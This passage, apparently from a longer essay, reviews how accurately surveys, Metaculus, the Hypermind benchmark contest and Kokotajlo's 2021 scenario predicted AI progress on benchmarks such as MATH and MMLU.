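The Python forecast was probably much too late, because Codex could write short functions from a description and a few examples by 2021. The clearest early miss was on Atari video games. Respondents gave an even chance that a program would beat professional testers on all of them by 2024, but DeepMind's Agent57 passed the human benchmark in March 2020, about five months after most people had answered. Respondents also erred in the other direction, expecting machines to beat the best Angry Birds players by late 2022, earlier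 than any other milestone. No machine had done so by June 2022, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that no large company had tried. Overall, the 2019 respondents' probabilities implied that 1.65 milestones would be reached by the start of 2022, and one was.

### What language researchers thought of scale

Two years after GPT-3, researchers in natural language processing (NLP) were much less convinced by scaling than they thought their colleagues were. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey from May and June 2022, with answers from 327 people who had co-written at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years. Respondents marked each statement as true or false, strongly or weakly, and then guessed how many of their colleagues would agree with it.

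The statement about scale claimed that larger versions of "established existing techniques", given any amount of compute and data that could exist this century, would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field. Only 17% agreed, while the average guess was that 47% would. This was the largest gap between guessed and actual agreement in the survey.

Respondents could expect larger models to be useful and still reject the statement, so the 17% does not measure how common that expectation was. Anyone who thought that even one important problem would need a new technique had to disagree. Someone who expected scaling plus InstructGPT-style training to transform the economy could also have disagreed. In the same survey, 57% said that recent work on large models was a significant step towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), and 73% found it plausible that automation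 by AI would change society this century at least as much as the industrial revolution did.

Many respondents thought the field had its priorities wrong. 72% said it focused too much on scale, and half thought that solving some important problems would require explicit representations of grammar or meaning based on linguistic theory. 30% expected funding and jobs in language research to fall by half from their peak in the ten years to 2032.

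Michael and colleagues suggest that public discussion of scaling did not reflect what researchers in the field believed. Anyone who judged expert opinion by the tone of that discussion would have counted nearly three times as many believers in scaling as there were. However, the survey sample is itself skewed. It covers about 5% of those eligible, and 73% of respondents were academics, 58% were in the United States, and 37% had heard of the survey through Twitter.

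### Public forecasts after GPT-3

Anyone can enter a forecast on Metaculus, a website that combines users' predictions and lets them change their minds at any time. In 2020 it opened two questions about general AI, whose criteria show how people at the time tried to make the idea testable. The question about a "weakly general" system requires a single system to do four things:

- pass a text-based Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Prize's silver award
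- score at least 90% on a hard version of the Winograd Schema Challenge
- do as well as the top quarter of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, from images of its pages
- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from less than 100 hours of play

The question about a full general system has harder criteria. Under its revised wording, the system must pass a two-hour Turing test with sound and images, use a robot to assemble a complicated model car, average 90% on MMLU with at least 75% in every subject, and score 90% on a set of interview-level programming problems.

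Since one system has to meet every criterion, the date depends on whichever criterion is met last. If each of four tests has an 80% chance of being passed by some year, independently of the others, the chance that all four have been passed is 41%. The forecast date can therefore be far off even when most of the criteria have been met. GPT-4 came close on the pronoun puzzles and scored 700 out of 800 on SAT mathematics in 2023, but a company selling a language model has little reason to train it to play Montezuma's Revenge.

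The best-known change in the median forecast for the "weakly general" question came in the spring of 2022, when Google and DeepMind published several strong models within weeks of each other. The median dropped from the early 2040s to the early 2030s. Just before the drop, nearly two years after GPT-3, forecasters still expected even this weaker system to be about 20 years away.

Some individuals had revised their forecasts earlier. In August 2020, LessWrong ran a thread in which people drew their own probability distributions for the arrival of human-level AI and explained them. Its opening example came from Alex Irpan, a robotics researcher at Google. In 2015 he had given a 10% chance by 2045 and a 50% chance by 2050. He now gave 10% by 2035 and 50% by 2045, partly because he had come to think compute mattered more than he had assumed. He moved his 10% date twice as far as his median, which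 is a natural response to evidence that a simple method might be enough. The thread is less useful as a collective forecast because its participants chose to take part and didn't all mean the same thing by human-level AI.

According to Open Philanthropy, an analysis of 64 resolved AI questions on Metaculus in July 2021 found weak and inconclusive signs that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. There was no strong evidence at this stage that public forecasts generally underestimated the pace of AI progress.

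### A contest to predict benchmark scores

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, set up an AI forecasting contest whose first predictions could be checked within a year. His group paid the forecasting company Hypermind to run it. Professional forecasters predicted the best published score on each of four benchmarks as of 30 June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. They gave full probability distributions, and the prize fund of $5,000 per benchmark was divided under a rule that rewarded them for stating their real uncertainty.

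The benchmarks included MMLU, the test of academic knowledge, and MATH, a collection of problems from high-school mathematics competitions, published earlier that year. MATH problems are not multiple-choice, so a model can hardly score by guessing. The record at the time was 6.9%. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, compared the first set of forecasts with the results.

| Benchmark | Task | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
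|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in short videos | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Classifying images altered to mislead the model | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell far out in the tails of the forecasters' distributions. The forecasters had expected a MATH score of about 52% in 2025, with a likely range of roughly 40% to 60%. Google nearly reached 52% three years early. Their central forecast for MMLU in June 2023 was 63.4%, which DeepMind's Chinchilla passed in March 2022.

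The forecasters underestimated progress, but they were not especially conservative for their time. Steinhardt was surprised in 2021 that they expected more than 50% on MATH by 2025, since he thought the test would stay hard for longer. When his group released MATH, at least one person told them the test was pointless because the problems were so far beyond what models could do. He concluded that the typical machine-learning researcher would have done worse than the forecasters, though his only evidence was anecdotes like this one.

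### Why MATH rose so much faster than expected

The 50.3% came from Minerva, a version of Google's PaLM. Lewkowycz and colleagues, who built it, published enough results to separate the sources of the gain. All four results below used worked examples with the reasoning written out.

| System | Score on MATH |
|---|---|
| PaLM, 540 billion parameters | 8.8% |
| Minerva, 540 billion parameters, one attempt | 33.6% |
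| Minerva, 540 billion parameters, majority vote | 50.3% |
| Minerva, 8 billion parameters, majority vote | 25.4% |

Google made Minerva by training PaLM further on scientific papers and on web pages containing mathematics, keeping the formulas that ordinary web-cleaning software strips out. For the majority vote, the model wrote many solutions to each problem, and the most common final answer counted. This works because wrong solutions tend to end in different answers, while correct ones agree. A model whose individual solutions are right only a third of the time can therefore get well over a third of the problems right by majority vote.

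PaLM had three times as many parameters as GPT-3, yet without these additions it scored lower than the forecasters had predicted. The small Minerva, with a twentieth of GPT-3's parameters, scored twice what they had predicted. So the forecasters had not underestimated the effect of size. The MATH paper had noted that accuracy rose very slowly with model size and that substantial progress would need better methods. This was right, but the methods took only about a year to appear. Some GPT-3 users had already found in 2020 that writing out the steps helped, so an attentive forecaster had at least one clue.

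The forecasters' ranges were also too narrow, only partly because Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution they could enter. Eli Lifland, who took part and later published his predictions, thought that even without the limit, the result would very probably have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, whose members could draw any distribution they liked. They put 50.3% at around the 75th percentile for 2026.

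A reader of Steinhardt's post suggested a better starting point, which was how scores on other new benchmarks had changed soon after publication. On LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, the record rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. A low score on a test that few people have worked on partly reflects that lack of effort, so a sensible forecast would allow for a jump.

The size of the miss in 2022 was also partly due to chance. Google released Minerva on 30 June, the day the forecasts were to be judged. If it had come out a day later, the record on 30 June would still have been about 7%, and the forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic in 2022 and then missed badly in 2023. A benchmark record jumps when someone publishes a better result, so a single date is a poor test of whether a forecaster understood the trend.

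### What forecasters did after the first miss

Steinhardt entered his own forecasts in July 2022, and *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports the results. The record on MATH by June 2023 was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his distribution. It came from a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained further on mathematics. GPT-4's 86.4% on MMLU was at his 66th percentile. Metaculus's forecasts were about as accurate as his, or slightly more so. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH, but as late as July 2022 they expected only about 72.5% on MMLU, and the result was again far outside their range.

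Steinhardt had written down his reasons in advance, so he could check those too. For MATH, he had listed possible improvements, including larger models and better use of written-out reasoning, and estimated how many points each might add. Most of these improvements happened, but he had forgotten that larger models would also be trained on more text, and that the next record-holder might use less mathematical text than Minerva had. He judged the forecast good and the reasoning somewhat less so, though two results are limited evidence.

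The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provided a larger comparison. In the second half of 2022, it collected predictions from AI specialists and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records on general questions. In the first stage, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance of a MATH score above 55% by 2024. Minerva had already scored 50.3%, but many of them had evidently not heard of it. They later raised their forecasts, at least one of them citing the failure of the Hypermind contest. The specialists' final median forecast for 2024 was a score of 80%.

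The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, checked the results in 2025. Both groups had underestimated the pace of progress, though the specialists' knowledge of the field helped. Across three benchmarks and a question about a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of about 10%, and the specialists about 25%. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reported gold-medal scores in July 2025. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of that outcome by 2025.

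The original contest's forecast for its final year was no more accurate. In January 2025, DeepSeek reported that its R1 model scored 97.3% on 500 problems from MATH, nearly double the 52% that forecasters had predicted models would score on the whole set by June 2025.

Some readers concluded that all AI forecasts should have earlier dates. A reply in the discussion of *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020 2022* cautioned against this because earlier Metaculus results had shown a slight error in the opposite direction. The commenter thought MATH and MMLU were more relevant to general ability than the average Metaculus question, but not by enough to outweigh the other results. That was reasonable in 2022, but forecasters underestimated progress again in 2023 and 2025, which weakens the argument, at least for tests of knowledge and mathematics.

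### Kokotajlo's year-by-year scenario

In August 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had proposed imagining a trillion times more compute, tried a different kind of forecast in *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021). He wrote a history of 2022, then wrote each year through 2026 on the assumption that the previous years had happened as he described. He aimed for a story to which he knew of no equally detailed alternative that was clearly more plausible.

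He objected that most stories about the future are written backwards, with an ending in mind. A writer who works forwards has to say what companies and users do next with what they have. But errors compound from one year to the next, so even the most plausible story is likely to be wrong somewhere, and the method is better suited to finding consequences than to estimating probabilities.

The table compares some of the main predictions with events.

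| Year in the scenario | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Developers fine-tune large models into chatbots that are fun but erratic, and people pay for them | OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a paid version three months later |
| 2022 | Programmers build libraries for combining prompts into larger programs | LangChain, a popular library of this kind, appeared in October 2022 |
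| 2024 | The largest training run uses about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Epoch AI gives about this figure for Gemini Ultra, released in December 2023 |
| 2024 | Hype fades and the number of chatbot users grows more slowly | ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users by October 2025 |
| 2025 | An AI built around a language model plays the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as human experts | Meta's Cicero ranked in the top 10% of players in an online league in 2022 |

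The most striking forecast was about chatbots. Kokotajlo predicted that developers would train the models to converse, and that people would enjoy talking to them even if the models were unreliable. OpenAI had not yet published InstructGPT, and most people discussing GPT-3 in 2021 were thinking about prompts and applications built on them.

He also expected revenue to more than cover the cost of training. This was right in a narrow sense, since OpenAI's revenue for 2024 was reportedly about $3.7 billion, many times what GPT-4 had cost to train. But the company reportedly lost about $5 billion that year, because it also had to pay its staff, run its existing models and develop new ones.

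Kokotajlo expected governments and political movements to use language models for propaganda and censorship, and the internet to break up into ideological territories with their own technology. OpenAI reported in May 2024 that groups in Russia, China, Iran and Israel had used its models in covert influence campaigns, but that none had gained a large audience. Kokotajlo said in 2025 that one of his territories, run by Mormons, "totally didn't happen". He thought Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter and Donald Trump's founding of Truth Social fitted the general trend, though he admitted that Twitter still had many left-wing users.

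### Grading the scenario

In early 2025, a LessWrong user picked out 35 predictions from the years 2022 to 2024 and graded them. The totals below are the sums of the yearly rows. The user's own totals for partly correct and wrong predictions are each one lower.

| Year | Correct | Partly correct or unclear | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

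The share of fully correct predictions fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024, as one would expect when each year's predictions build on those for the year before. The grader thought that the technical predictions were more accurate than those about society, and that Kokotajlo had underestimated what models would be able to do.

This is a good record, but the grading was informal. The grader spent about an hour on it, relied mostly on intuition, and decided what counted as a prediction. One item was that in 2022 "the hype is building", which almost any observer could have marked as correct. The grader also changed several marks after showing a draft to Lifland, who was working with Kokotajlo on a new scenario at the time. At least one reader disagreed with the mark for the prediction that hype would fade in 2024, and thought Kokotajlo had been exactly right. Many of the items also depend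 on one another. Someone who expected popular chatbots would get several of them right at once, so the 35 grades are much weaker evidence than 35 independent tests would be.

People also paid attention to this scenario because its predictions had proved accurate, so it raises the same selection problem as the best GPT-3 outputs. Few people wrote anything so detailed in 2021, which makes luck a less likely explanation for its accuracy. But one forecaster's record, chosen afterwards, can't show how well the method works for others.

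By 2026, more of the later years could be checked. Kokotajlo had expected developers to build assistants that combined a language model's general knowledge with the ability to pursue a goal, by placing a trained model in a larger system and improving the whole with reinforcement learning. This is a fair outline of how developers came to build AI agents, but he was wrong about the training tasks. He expected video games to be important both for training and as a product, and in 2025 he named this as the main thing he would change. Developers made more progress with programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the result and customers will pay for it.

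### How far off the methods were

The forecasts are easiest to compare where someone gave a date for a definite level of performance.

| Forecast | Expected | Reached | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 survey: beat professional testers on all Atari games | 2024 | March 2020 | About 4 years early |
| Hypermind: about 52% on MATH | June 2025 | June 2022 (50.3%) | About 3 years early |
| Hypermind: 63.4% on MMLU | June 2023 | March 2022 | 15 months early |
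| Kokotajlo: expert play at Diplomacy | 2025 | November 2022 | 2 to 3 years early |
| Kokotajlo: training run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2024 | December 2023 | About right |

If a forecaster gives an event an even chance of happening by 2024, it should happen sooner about half the time, so an early arrival is not by itself a mistake. The stronger evidence against the Hypermind forecasters is that results fell outside nearly the entire range they forecast, on two benchmarks in 2022 and again on MMLU in 2023.

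Forecasters underestimated progress on mathematics and academic knowledge, but slightly overestimated it on recognising deliberately altered images. Survey respondents in 2016 had also overestimated progress overall, since their probabilities implied that about four milestones would be reached by 2022 and only two were. However, the date by which they gave the Atari milestone an even chance of being reached was 2033, 13 years too late.

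For MATH, at least, recent information made more difference than the choice of method. Hypermind's forecasters missed the 2022 score by 38 points when they had only seen models score below 10%. A year later, after Minerva, they and Metaculus both forecast ranges that included the next result.
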